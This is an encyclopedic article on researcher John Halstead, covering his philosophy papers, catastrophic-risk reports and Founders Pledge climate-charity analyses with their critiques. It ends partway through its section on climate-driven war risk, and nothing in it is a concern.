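# John Halstead: from Oxford philosophy to research on charities, climate and AI risk

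## Career and philosophical work

John Halstead researches the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. His work there concerns the misuse of AI and the use of cost-benefit analysis in designing AI policy. He trained as a political philosopher and worked on charities and climate change before turning to AI.

Halstead spent much of his career in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members pay close attention to neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its size, because an extra pound usually achieves more where little has been spent. Many also hold some form of longtermism, which Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* defines as the idea that influencing the long-term future, thousands of years ahead and more, is a key moral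 priority. Longtermists have a particular reason to fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Such an event would harm the people alive at the time and also cut off everyone who might have come after them.

### Posts and dates

Halstead earned a DPhil from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. His thesis, *Government for the people: The primacy of substance in the justification of democracy*, was deposited in the university's archive on 4 December 2015. Earlier that year he had presented a paper drawn from the same work at the Harvard Graduate Conference in Political Theory. When the journal version, *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, came out in 2016, he was a seminar leader in political philosophy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

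In the same years he was a research analyst at the Centre for Effective Altruism, on its Global Priorities Project. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, lists the job in his author profile but gives no dates for it. The project's reports with his name on them appeared in 2016 and 2017. He went on to Founders Pledge, where he researched charities for donors, and to the Forethought Foundation. He has also worked for a television company. GovAI's profile of him gives no dates for any of these jobs, but he began writing his climate report in 2021, as part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism.

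Halstead was connected to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an existential risk research centre, through the Global Priorities Project. The institute ran the project jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), the project's first big report, lists Halstead under the project and only Andrew Snyder-Beattie under the institute. The student newspaper Cherwell later credited the 2017 report to the institute and quoted Halstead on its aims, which may have blurred the distinction between the two affiliations. None of these documents lists a post for him at the institute.

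### Value pumps and incomparable options

His earliest journal article concerns the value pump, or money pump, a standard argument in the theory of rational choice. In a value pump, a person makes a series of trades, each acceptable to her, and ends up worse off than when she began.

Suppose a woman choosing a holiday finds a week in Rome and a week in Lisbon so different that neither is better, though they are not exactly equal either. She prefers Rome with £50 of spending money to Rome without it. She starts with Rome and the £50. A trader offers her Lisbon in exchange, and she may accept because she does not rank Lisbon below what she has. For the same reason, she may then trade Lisbon for Rome without the £50. She now has a holiday she ranks below the one she started with, even though neither trade went against her preferences.

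Some philosophers conclude from stories like this that options cannot be incomparable, because anyone who treated them as incomparable would be vulnerable to the pump. Others conclude that past choices matter to present ones. On this view, the woman should refuse plain Rome because she has already given up Rome with £50, although she could have accepted it if she had started with Lisbon. Philosophers also use the pump to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. One axiom requires preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If the woman preferred Lisbon to Rome with £50, plain Rome to Lisbon, and Rome with £50 to plain Rome, she would pay a small fee for each swap and return to her first holiday three fees poorer.

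All these arguments rely on the premise that losing out in a value pump is a sign of irrationality. In *The Impotence of the Value Pump*, Halstead (2015) holds that the loss gives no reason at all to think the person irrational. Intransitive preferences might still be irrational, but philosophers would need a different argument to show it.

The obvious answer is that a woman who knows both offers are coming can see that the two trades together leave her with plain Rome, when she could have kept Rome and the £50. Accepting both looks like a clear mistake, yet it is hard to say which trade was the mistake. Lisbon was no worse than what she gave up for it, and plain Rome was no worse than Lisbon, the only alternative left. The dispute therefore depends on whether rationality governs single choices or whole plans. A philosopher who thinks it governs plans will find the claim that the loss gives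 *no* reason much too strong.

Halstead returned to incomparability in 2018 in *The small improvement argument, epistemicism and incomparability*, written with Edmund Tweedy Flanigan. The small improvement argument uses the same three holidays. If Rome and Lisbon were exactly equal, adding £50 to Rome would make it better than Lisbon. It does not seem to, so they are not equal, and since neither is better, they must be incomparable. Some philosophers suspect that the puzzle comes only from the vagueness of "better". Those who had developed this idea all assumed supervaluationism, on which a vague statement is true only if it holds on every acceptable way of making it precise. Flanigan and Halstead worked out what follows from a rival theory, epistemicism, on which vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If epistemicism is true, the two holidays are comparable, but the woman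 cannot tell how they compare. Nor can they be "on a par", a fourth relation that some philosophers add to better, worse and equal. These conclusions depend on accepting epistemicism, which is demanding because it also implies that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else.

### Whether the numbers count

A problem closer to charity and public policy is how to weigh many small harms against one large one. Most people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, which involves adding up harms across people. Yet most would not add up headaches in the same way, and would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

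The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve tried to reconcile them with a principle he called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and the right choice satisfies the greatest sum of the claims that count. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a death has a strength of 100, a bedridden life 40 and a headache 0.01, and a claim needs a strength of at least 25 to count. Three people facing a bedridden life have a combined strength of 120, which outweighs one death. A billion headaches have a combined strength of ten million, but they don't outweigh the death because each is too weak to count.

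Halstead's reply, *The Numbers Always Count*, appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2016. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that Voorhoeve's principle does not justify the two intuitions but ultimately rests on them. He argues that we ought not to trust the intuition against adding up, and so ought not to trust the principle either. He also contends that the nonaggregative part of the theory has unacceptable implications, which other nonaggregative views share.

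Risk is a familiar problem for such views. Suppose a pill cures a headache but has a one in ten million chance of killing the person who takes it. Most people would take it, just as they would cross a road to buy an aspirin. If ten million people take it, we should expect one death. Someone who holds that no number of headaches can outweigh a death therefore seems committed to withholding the pill from all of them, against the wishes of each. The usual response is to judge the policy by each person's prospects beforehand, but then the same death counts differently depending on whether anyone could have identified the victim in advance.

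Voorhoeve had offered an answer to the charge of circularity in the same article that Halstead criticised. He bases the cut-off on what a person may reasonably put first from her own point of view. Someone who would otherwise be bedridden for life could decently ask for help ahead of a stranger who would otherwise die, but someone with a headache could not. This does more than restate the intuition, but it depends on a further judgement about how much people may favour themselves, and a critic who distrusts the judgement about headaches may distrust this one for similar reasons. If Halstead is right, no benefit is too small to matter when enough people receive it, which makes it much easier to compare different causes on a single scale.

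### Democracy and its results

The thesis and *High Stakes Instrumentalism* are about what justifies democracy. Instrumentalists judge a political procedure by its outcomes. Intrinsic proceduralists hold that people have a right to an equal say however they use it, so disenfranchising women is unjust even if nobody's interests suffer. Halstead defines democracy purely as a procedure that gives everyone in the group equal opportunities to influence decisions. Judicial review is undemocratic on this definition because it lets a few unelected judges override the majority.

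In the thesis he took the extreme position that we ought to accept massive political inequality to avoid even a minor injustice in outcomes. The argument in the article requires readers to accept far less. Halstead points out that most theorists who value an equal say for its own sake already limit it. Thomas Christiano would allow undemocratic institutions to protect liberal rights and an economic minimum, and John Rawls denied majorities the right to take away a social minimum that covers basic needs. Halstead draws the principle in his title from such passages: if every procedure in one set would produce severely unjust outcomes and the procedures in another feasible set would not, we ought to use the second set because of its results.

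Halstead adds the premise that in most areas of policy, in every existing democracy, some procedures would avoid severe injustice, and all of them are undemocratic. Together the premises imply that every democracy ought to hand most areas of policy to undemocratic procedures. Halstead does not assert this conclusion. He takes the principle from his opponents without defending it, and says he is unsure whether the added premise is true. He does defend the claim that democracies routinely commit grave injustices across most of what they do.

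Halstead supports his argument with a series of cases. In Florida, selling ten grams of ecstasy carried a sentence of three to thirty years, although acute harm follows about one in 10,000 exposures to the drug, compared with one in 350 exposures to horse riding. On foreign aid, he calculates that even if the West's $2.3 trillion had achieved nothing except the eradication of smallpox, it would have saved lives at $46,000 each, yet most voters in rich democracies want to give less. The other cases are the war on terror, climate policy, factory farming and immigration controls. He answers the objection that lobbies rather than voters produce these policies by asking whether each policy would change if majority opinion did. He thinks most of them plainly would. For the rest, he sees little hope in making the procedure more democratic, because the policies are so popular.

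The comparison of ecstasy with horse riding shows how arbitrary the penalties are. Halstead's remark that the war on terror killed 55 times as many people as terrorism did is a weaker example, because it doesn't account for attacks the war may have prevented. He names Brian Barry, who took the opposing view in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), as one of the few philosophers to have explicitly denied that democracies often make grave mistakes. Anyone who shares Barry's view can still accept the principle for emergencies.

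A reader who grants all the cases can still object that the principle does not cover a panel of drug experts. It compares procedures that would produce severe injustice with procedures that would not, and the panel would probably make some grave errors too, though fewer. Halstead can reply that the principle applies to each decision separately, so the panel only has to get this one right. But countries set up institutions for years at a time, without knowing which decisions those institutions will get wrong. A principle of minimising grave errors would cover the panel, but that is not the principle he found in Christiano and Rawls. The objection does not affect his more modest point that a philosopher who rejects rule by experts, or Jason Brennan's proposal to disenfranchise incompetent voters, has to argue about results and cannot simply appeal to equality.

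### Reports on catastrophic risk

Halstead also briefly lists the neglect of catastrophic and existential risks, which he worked on at the Global Priorities Project, as a failure of democracy. In the 2016 report, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues asked which global catastrophes are possible, how likely they are, how they affect one another, and who should do what about them. Under the definition Gizmodo quoted, a global catastrophe is one that would kill roughly a tenth of the world's population or do comparable harm.

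In 2017, Halstead wrote the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* with Sebastian Farquhar and four others, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry. It covered more severe risks than the previous year's report, those that threaten humanity's whole future, and had a more practical focus on what diplomats could do about them. *Existential Risk* gives several reasons why governments spend too little on such risks. A country that reduces one bears the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot vote. People also respond weakly to scale. In a 1992 study, three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil ponds. That finding also lends some support to Halstead's distrust of intuitions about very large numbers of small harms.

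The recommendations began with a two-day workshop in Oxford, where twenty academics and policy-makers produced more than 140 possible objectives, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Their three favourites were side-events at conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. After two more workshops and advice from over 50 researchers and officials, only the pandemic planning remained as a separate recommendation.

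The Global Priorities Project wanted health and security bodies from many countries to rehearse together for a pathogen designed to defeat the usual countermeasures. It argued that existing exercises dealt mostly with natural outbreaks, at national or regional level, and that those covering deliberate attacks assumed known diseases such as plague and smallpox. It judged that making a pathogen able to threaten humanity's long-term future was close to impossible in 2017, but expected falling costs and spreading expertise to change that.

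They also recommended rules for research on solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The technique might limit extreme warming. Following the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, the report put the chance of an eventual 6°C of warming at about 10%, and of 10°C at about 3%, on a medium-high path of emissions. But if a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had suppressed would arrive very fast. They took no position on whether it was time for rules on deployment. They argued that additional political work had a relatively high chance of making a difference because the field was neglected, receiving only about $11 million a year as of 2013.

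Their remaining recommendation was to build international support for reducing existential risk, through declarations, reports, training courses, political representation for future generations and possibly a United Nations office. This is the vaguest of the three, and its benefits would be hardest to measure. They base all three on the ethical argument that the future at stake is so large that even a tiny chance of preventing its loss has enormous expected value. They warn against overconfidence in that reasoning, and they do not estimate how far any of their proposals would reduce the risk.

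## Research for donors at Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge is a London charity whose members are entrepreneurs who commit to give away at least 2% of their personal proceeds from selling a company. By October 2024, 1,970 entrepreneurs had pledged shares worth $10.3 billion and donated $1.4 billion. The money tends to arrive all at once when a sale goes through, and few founders have time to study the causes they care about. The charity's research team studied causes for them and recommended particular charities.

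Halstead led applied research at Founders Pledge and, in the early years, its climate work. His report on climate change came out in 2018. Johannes Ackva has led the climate work since 2020. The *Climate change executive summary* came out under both their names in October 2020 (Ackva and Halstead, 2020).

### Choosing climate charities

*Climate change* (Halstead, 2018) covers the science, economics and politics of the problem, and then what donors could do about it. Global efforts to cut emissions had failed up to then, and Halstead wanted to know where extra philanthropic money would help most. A donor only has to find the best use for the next million pounds, rather than plan a whole energy system as a government must.

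He scored each type of climate work on its importance, tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness. The importance figures came from the models in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Fifth Assessment Report. According to SoGive's *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN*, a later critique by a British charity analyst, Founders Pledge put the margin of error at about six points and so treated the top four areas as equally worth considering. Forestry was one of these four, well ahead of energy efficiency in fifth place.

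In the forum discussion of the report, *New research on effective climate charities*, Halstead explained some of the rankings. He expected solar and wind power to play a large part in cutting emissions, but ranked them low because they already attracted so much money and attention. He thought campaigning for an American carbon price was intractable unless the Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He left out meat substitutes because he had no time to research them properly.

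To earn a recommendation, a charity had to work in one of the four areas and be a strong organisation with a good record, cost-effective plans and room for more money. Halstead chose two that try to change policy. The Clean Air Task Force is an American group that campaigns on power-plant pollution and on neglected technologies such as carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. The Coalition for Rainforest Nations represents more than 50 countries in climate negotiations. He did not choose Cool Earth, until then a favourite of effective altruists, because protecting one patch of forest may push loggers into the next and it is hard to verify that the protection lasts.

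An employee of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory questioned the use of neglectedness, arguing that donors had given up on nuclear power because it could not compete on cost, so its neglect was a reason to rate it lower. Halstead replied that China and South Korea built reactors cheaply, and that the task force had a plausible plan for lowering costs elsewhere. He thought the plan would probably fail, but that even a small chance of making nuclear power about as cheap as gas was worth funding.

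The critic's point is generally good, since other donors' reluctance is evidence about whether a cause is worth funding. How much it matters here depends on whether those donors had looked at the costs or simply disliked nuclear power. The importance scores were also questionable. The critic noted that Project Drawdown, another ranking of climate solutions, put the emissions averted by nuclear power at 16 billion tonnes, compared with 136 billion in Halstead's report. Halstead thought Drawdown's method was unreliable because it assessed technologies one at a time, even though the cost of each depends on the rest of the electricity system.

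### The estimate for the rainforest coalition

In 2005 the rainforest coalition launched REDD+, a United Nations scheme that pays countries for reducing deforestation. A country earns about $5 for every tonne of emissions it avoids relative to its historical rate. Founders Pledge estimated the coalition's impact from how much forest funding it had brought about and how many tonnes of emissions that money would avert.

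| | Pessimistic | Realistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional REDD+ funding, 2006–14 | $5bn | $7.5bn | $9.8bn |
| Years of that funding due to the coalition | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Deduction for side-effects | 28% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| Cost of averting a tonne | $30 | $15 | $5 |
| Tonnes averted | 15m | 160m | 1,369m |
| Coalition's spending, 2004–17 | $39m | $39m | $39m |
| Coalition's spending per tonne | $2.60 | $0.24 | $0.03 |

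In the realistic case, $7.5 billion over eight years comes to about $940 million a year, or $2.8 billion over three years. This falls to $2.4 billion after a deduction for how emissions respond to cheaper ways of cutting them and for money that only moved from one year to another. At $15 a tonne, $2.4 billion averts 160 million tonnes, so the coalition's $39 million works out to 24 cents a tonne.

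The pessimistic and optimistic results differ by a factor of about 90, mostly because the number of years and the cost per tonne each vary sixfold. Founders Pledge called the number of years a subjective estimate. If the coalition brought about one year of funding instead of three, the realistic figure would rise to 73 cents. The cost per tonne could also be much higher. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later gave REDD+ an 80% confidence range of $6 to $62. At $62 and three years of funding, the coalition's cost would be about $1. At $62 and one year, it would be about $3, still far below the roughly $100 a tonne that Ackva uses as a benchmark for reliable direct action.

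The table leaves out a more damaging assumption, that the REDD+ money would otherwise have achieved nothing. SoGive argued that much of it probably came out of existing budgets for climate or foreign aid. If 90% of the money would otherwise have gone to equally good climate work, the coalition's contribution shrinks to a tenth, and the figure rises from 24 cents to $2.43. It passes $10 once the share reaches about 98%. If the money came from better projects, the coalition would have done harm.

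Halstead replied to Sanjay, who had posted the critique for SoGive. He accepted that the model had a gap, but thought it justified only a very modest reduction. He argued that carbon prices around the world were mostly below $10 a tonne, so companies had little reason to pay for anything more expensive, and cheap forest credits would attract money that would not otherwise have gone to climate work. He added that almost every cost-effectiveness estimate leaves out what the money would have done elsewhere.

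Another commenter, Max Daniel, pointed out that this last answer missed the objection. Most estimates can ignore what the donor would otherwise do with the money, because the donor is going to compare charities anyway. But the coalition exists to redirect other people's money, so its effect depends on what those people would otherwise have done with it. Halstead's argument about carbon prices is a better defence, but it applies to companies, and most of the money came from governments.

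SoGive also found that the scheme had paid for only 255 million tonnes, about 4% of the 6.3 billion the UN had approved. At $5 a tonne, that is $1.3 billion, well short of even the $5 billion in the pessimistic scenario. Brazil had produced over 90% of the reductions and was cutting its spending on forest protection. Halstead conceded that the $5 billion was probably too high, but pointed out that the same scenario assumed a cost of $30 a tonne, which offset the error. He also said the model was meant to cover all the money REDD+ would ever pay out. SoGive still thought the coalition was a fairly good charity, but found the case for the Clean Air Task Force much more convincing.

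### The Climate Change Fund and the Clean Air Task Force

Founders Pledge began making grants from its Climate Change Fund in 2020. The fund pools gifts so small donors can support organisations that need large sums. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) puts its investments at $40 million for 2025, with at least as much planned for 2026.

The Clean Air Task Force kept its recommendation. Halstead's *Addressing climate change* later named the task force, Carbon180 and TerraPraxis among the charities the fund recommended, but did not mention the rainforest coalition. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* describes how a $4 million grant helped the task force expand into China, India and other emerging economies from 2021.

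The 2018 estimate for the task force's future work was 3.41 tonnes averted per dollar, or about 29 cents a tonne, with a range from 3 cents to $5.50. Six years later, *Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective* used the same figure to compare the fund with health and animal charities. A commenter there said the number was not credible because it relied on the task force's campaigning making reactors cheap enough to replace 0.5% to 2% of coal power, and that the true share was far lower.

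Ackva agreed that nobody should rely on the old calculation but defended a range of roughly 10 cents to $10 a tonne on other grounds. Direct action can avert a tonne for about $100. If advocacy multiplies the effect of money by ten, the cost falls to $10, and focusing on innovation or on bringing in other funders might cut it tenfold again. These multipliers are also guesses, although Ackva cited political science research for the first. In an earlier exchange under *Climate recommendations in EA*, he said that the fund had not based any grants on such estimates. He called them "clearly wrong" and useful mainly for explaining why a strategy might work. The fund now focuses more on comparing types of climate work, since a donor only needs to know which is better.

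The task force's best-known success may have increased emissions. In 2018 the task force helped win 45Q, an American tax credit for carbon capture, and it later campaigned to increase the credit. A critic in the same discussion calculated that a credit of $85 a tonne would pay a coal plant capturing 80% of its emissions about 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to keep open some plants that wind farms would otherwise replace. The critic cited a plant in North Dakota whose new owner called the credit essential. Founders Pledge had put the chance that the credit would have no effect at 50% and the chance that it would do harm at zero.

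Supporters of the credit answered that coal was declining regardless, and that cement and chemical works would eventually need carbon capture. They may well be right that the credit does more good than harm. But if some of the possible outcomes are negative, an estimate whose worst case is zero overstates the average.

The fund has since moved away from bets on single technologies. *Nuclear power advocacy* criticises climate donors' support for reactors. In a reply to Matt there, Ackva wrote that only one of the fund's grants in 2024 and 2025 was for nuclear power alone. Most of the fund's recent money has gone to defending climate policies that help many technologies.

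### Economic growth and randomised trials

Hauke Hillebrandt, who worked with Halstead on the growth essay, compared climate work with help for the world's poorest people by measuring both against cash transfers to the very poor. In the realistic case of his *Global development interventions are generally more effective than climate change interventions*, a tonne of carbon dioxide does $417 of damage, and a dollar is worth 1,260 times as much to a cash recipient as to an American on the median income. Averting a tonne is therefore worth 33 cents in cash transfers. Per dollar, climate work at $10 a tonne does about a thirtieth as much good as cash. At the rainforest coalition's 24 cents a tonne, it does about 1.4 times as much good as cash, but the typical charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does about eight times as much.

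Hillebrandt conceded that it was not quite fair to compare climate advocacy with delivering aid directly, and that the fairer comparison was with attempts to change development policy. He and Halstead made the case for such attempts in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 January 2020.

In *Growth and the case against randomista development*, Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020) criticised an approach popular among effective altruists. "Randomista development" means evaluating and promoting programmes that can be tested in randomised controlled trials, as GiveWell does mainly in health. In such a trial, researchers choose at random who receives a programme and compare them with people who do not. In 2020, 45% of the money granted through EA Funds, a donation platform for the movement, went to health and development, and almost all of that went to work of this kind.

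The essay's summary makes three claims that Hillebrandt and Halstead called "quite weak". They wrote that prominent economists had given plausible reasons to think that research and advocacy for growth in poorer countries was more cost-effective. Effective altruists, they said, had paid too little attention to those reasons, and those focused on people alive today should make testing them a priority. The body of the essay makes a stronger claim, that growth work can often be orders of magnitude more cost-effective than funding proven programmes. Hillebrandt and Halstead drew heavily on the Oxford economist Lant Pritchett and started from the view that economic growth explains a large share of the differences in human welfare. They left for later the harder comparison with "hits-based" randomista development, which accepts many failures in the search for a few very large successes.

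The argument rests on an expected-value calculation, illustrated here with invented numbers. A country of 50 million people with an average income of $2,000 produces $100 billion a year. If a reform adds one percentage point to growth for ten years, the country is about 1% richer in the first year and 10% richer in the last, a total gain of roughly $55 billion. If $10 million of research and advocacy raises the chance of that reform by one in 1,000, the expected gain is $55 million, or $5.50 per dollar spent. The expected gain per dollar would be $55 if the chance rose by one in 100, and 55 cents if it rose by one in 10,000.

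The result therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that no trial can measure. If that probability were one in 1,000, the advocacy would also fall short of GiveWell's typical charity, even if every dollar of growth went to people as poor as those who receive cash transfers. Supporters of growth work need evidence that advocacy sometimes makes a real difference to policy. Pritchett and Founders Pledge had both cited ICRIER, an Indian economic research institute, as an example. A critic in the discussion *Economic policy in poor countries* said the example was wrong.

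The same critic thought trials could contribute more to growth policy than their opponents allowed. A government can try road pricing or a local tax in some places and not others, and learn something useful for the whole country. The critic also disputed that trials had come to dominate economics, estimating that fewer than 10% of development economists work on them. If that is right, growth is less neglected within the profession than among effective altruists, and a donor should expect less from an extra economist than from an extra pound spent where few others are giving.

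Another objection was that bad economic advice can damage a whole country, whereas a small trial can expose a bad programme before it spreads. The proposed safeguard was to work only where the needed improvements were fairly obvious, and to give only advice that economists widely accept. This lowers the risk but leaves fewer opportunities, because advice that economists already agree on is less likely to need new research, and a government that has ignored it for years may have political reasons for doing so. Growth can also bring pollution, and a full calculation would have to subtract that harm.

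Others asked how much growth helps if most of the gains go to people already better off. *Inequality is a small problem for EA and economic growth* first estimated the problem at 90%, then cut the figure to 25% and changed its title after Alexander Berger found a spreadsheet error. Hillebrandt had also corrected a mistake in his climate comparison, an earlier version of which had reached the opposite conclusion. The growth essay later won a prize in the Forum's review of its first decade.

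## The 2022 report on climate change and longtermism

Halstead's longest work grew out of his research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He published it in 2022, and the current version, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023), is more than 430 pages long. Its nineteen reviewers included the climate scientists Matthew Huber, Dan Lunt and Andrew Watson, Johannes Ackva of Founders Pledge, and James Ozden of Extinction Rebellion. Halstead takes sole responsibility for the views and any mistakes, so the list of reviewers is evidence that specialists checked his material, but not that they accept his probabilities.

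Halstead says he thinks longtermism is correct. Some economists value future welfare less just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which William Nordhaus used, one death today counts for more than 100 deaths 500 years from now. Halstead answers that people's impatience about their own welfare has no bearing on how much other people's welfare matters. Carbon dioxide is a good test of the principle because its concentration in the atmosphere takes hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels. Sea levels will probably rise by 75 centimetres this century and by ten metres over 10,000 years.

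### Emissions and warming

Halstead assessed whether climate change could cause an existential catastrophe by estimating how much people will emit, how much warming will follow, and what effects the warming will have. Researchers had often treated RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as the likely result of carrying on as usual. He put its chance closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. It requires coal use per person to increase enormously while average income reaches $140,000 and clean technology barely improves. But the cost of installing solar power fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none of 2,905 model projections had shown a fall of more than 6% a year.

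In 2022 Halstead thought current policy would most likely lead to a medium-low emissions path, RCP4.5, with about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100. His summary gives a chance of about 5% for 4°C, but a later chapter gives 5% for anything above 3.5°C. The 3.5°C figure comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and assumes that the world follows RCP4.5. Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery also allowed emissions to vary, and their 90% range reached 3.9°C, which is probably closer to what Halstead meant in the summary. He expected policy to strengthen, making 2 to 2.5°C the most likely result.

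The 2017 report on existential risk that Halstead co-wrote put the chance of an eventual 6°C of warming at about 10%. In 2022 he put it well below 1% on current policy. Lower emissions explain part of the change, and better evidence on climate sensitivity, the warming that results from doubling carbon dioxide, explains the rest. Some older estimates assumed at the outset that every value up to 10°C or 20°C was equally likely, which left a lot of probability on extreme values. Newer ones combine physical theory, temperature records and evidence from ancient climates. Halstead notes that this evidence covers carbon dioxide concentrations up to about 1,100 parts per million, whereas burning all the recoverable fossil fuels would raise the concentration to about 1,600.

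Estimates of recoverable carbon range from one to three trillion tonnes. Some climate scientists had modelled burning five or even ten trillion, but much of the coal in those totals lies in narrow seams more than a kilometre underground, and miners could never extract most of it. Halstead uses three trillion tonnes, which would take 300 years to burn at current rates. Burning that much would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than about 9.5°C. Going beyond roughly 1.2 trillion tonnes would require setting fire to coal underground and collecting the gas, a technique that has failed commercially for over a century.

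### Impacts and tipping points

Halstead expects average living standards to keep rising despite the damage from climate change. Studies that add up losses sector by sector put the cost of 4°C of warming at around 5% of world output, while estimates based on the effects of past weather can reach 25%. He trusts the sector-by-sector studies more, but says they understate the harm because they leave out tipping points and any effect on economic growth.

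The choice of method matters most for poor, hot countries. At 4°C of warming, India's income per person in 2100 would be 8% or 15% lower than without climate change according to two sector-by-sector studies, and 80% lower according to the most pessimistic weather-based study. Even with an 80% loss, Indians would be more than three times as rich as today if the underlying growth forecast is right. Halstead doubts such forecasts for much of Africa, and thinks many people in poor countries may end up worse off than they are now.

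A blogger's *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes Halstead's conclusion that at 4°C of warming, total food production would very probably still be higher than it is today. According to Halstead, even 9.5°C would not destroy farming worldwide.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in the climate becomes self-reinforcing or very hard to reverse. The one with the largest possible effect is the breakup of low clouds, which reflect sunlight. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, these clouds broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming that had already occurred. Scientists disagree about whether this would happen. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could die if it did, and that survivors would find it much harder to recover from a later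 pandemic or nuclear war. But under RCP4.5, carbon dioxide reaches only about 550 parts per million in 2100, and he puts the chance of passing 1,200 by then below 0.1%.

He is also concerned about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. Its collapse would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa. In models, the chance of collapse at 4°C of warming is 1% to 5%, which he thinks is probably too low. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea levels by about five metres over a century and flood many large cities, especially in Asia.

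Extinction would require something worse. In a "moist greenhouse", the Earth's average temperature reaches about 67°C and the oceans slowly escape into space. In a "runaway greenhouse", they evaporate completely. One study, using what it called "the most alarmist assumptions possible", came close to a runaway at 3,300 parts per million, twice the concentration that burning all the recoverable fuel would produce. The planet has also been 17°C warmer than in pre-industrial times without either happening.

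Halstead uses similar evidence against Will Steffen and colleagues' "Hothouse Earth" hypothesis, which holds that 2°C of warming might set off feedbacks leading to much more. The feedbacks they list add only 0.47°C by 2100, and the Earth was 3°C warmer in the Pliocene without tipping into a hothouse.

Halstead goes further than his evidence when he writes in the summary that models and past climates suggest a runaway greenhouse is "impossible" to trigger with fossil fuels. In the relevant chapter he accepts that some doubt remains, and one researcher he consulted put the chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse at 10% if all the fuel were burned. Halstead suggests that this kind of doubt largely cancels out, because a world without emissions might enter another ice age. This answer is weak because people lived through the last ice age, whereas civilisation could not survive an average temperature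 of 67°C.

### The direct risk of extinction

Halstead calculates the direct risk in two ways. First, he estimates how likely people are to cause a moist or runaway greenhouse. Second, he pessimistically assumes that warming of 10°C, a level the economist Martin Weitzman used to illustrate a threat to civilisation, would be enough to cause extinction.

| Input | Greenhouse model | 10°C model |
|---|---|---|
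| Chance of burning all recoverable fossil fuels, over all time | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Chance of reaching the fatal condition if that happens | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 6 |
| Chance of extinction once it is reached | treated as certain | treated as certain |
| Risk of extinction | 1 in 5 million | about 1 in 3 million |

Both results are well below 1 in 100,000, the level he says he struggles to exceed. The second and third rows use cautious assumptions, since he doubts the 10% figure and doubts that 10°C would kill everyone. The results are low almost entirely because of the first row.

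That row depends on his judgement that, even if clean technology stagnated, there would be only a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning everything. One reviewer thought 1 in 100 was more plausible. That figure would make both results ten times higher, at 1 in 500,000 and about 1 in 300,000, which are still below his ceiling.

The calculation has a larger gap. Halstead gets 1 in 500,000 by considering a world in which decarbonisation stalls indefinitely, but then uses it as the total chance of burning all the fossil fuels. Elsewhere he describes another route, in which advanced AI causes explosive economic growth and the world burns through its fossil fuels within the century. He thinks there is a "decent chance" of such growth, but only a slim chance that it would lead to catastrophic warming, because the same technological progress should make clean energy cheap.

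If the chance of explosive growth is 10%, and the chance that it leads people to burn everything is 1 in 1,000, this route alone has a probability of 1 in 10,000, fifty times Halstead's figure for stalled decarbonisation. The greenhouse model would then give a risk of about 1 in 100,000, and the 10°C model about 1 in 60,000. His ceiling is therefore less secure than it appears in the table. He could fairly reply that the best way to reduce this risk is to make sure AI systems have good goals, as he argues in the report.

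In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord had estimated the direct risk at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Halstead, who did some of the research for the book's climate section, thinks this is far too high, partly because burning that much carbon would probably take several centuries.

### The risk through war

A hazard's indirect risks come from the other events it triggers. For climate change, Halstead concentrates on war between major powers, which could lead them to race for dangerous AI or build new biological weapons. In the most plausible path he finds to such a war, warming damages farming, hardship causes civil conflict, and the conflict draws in other states.

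Halstead finds little connection between climate change and the most dangerous rivalries. China's claim to Taiwan and Russia's reasons for invading Ukraine have almost nothing to do with climate. His model therefore assigns all the risk to India's rivalries with Pakistan and China. About 40% of workers in India and Pakistan are in agriculture, and the two countries have nuclear weapons and an unresolved dispute over Kashmir.

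His best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe through such a war. His pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000, and its stated inputs include the following:

- Climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan.
- Civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between them this century.
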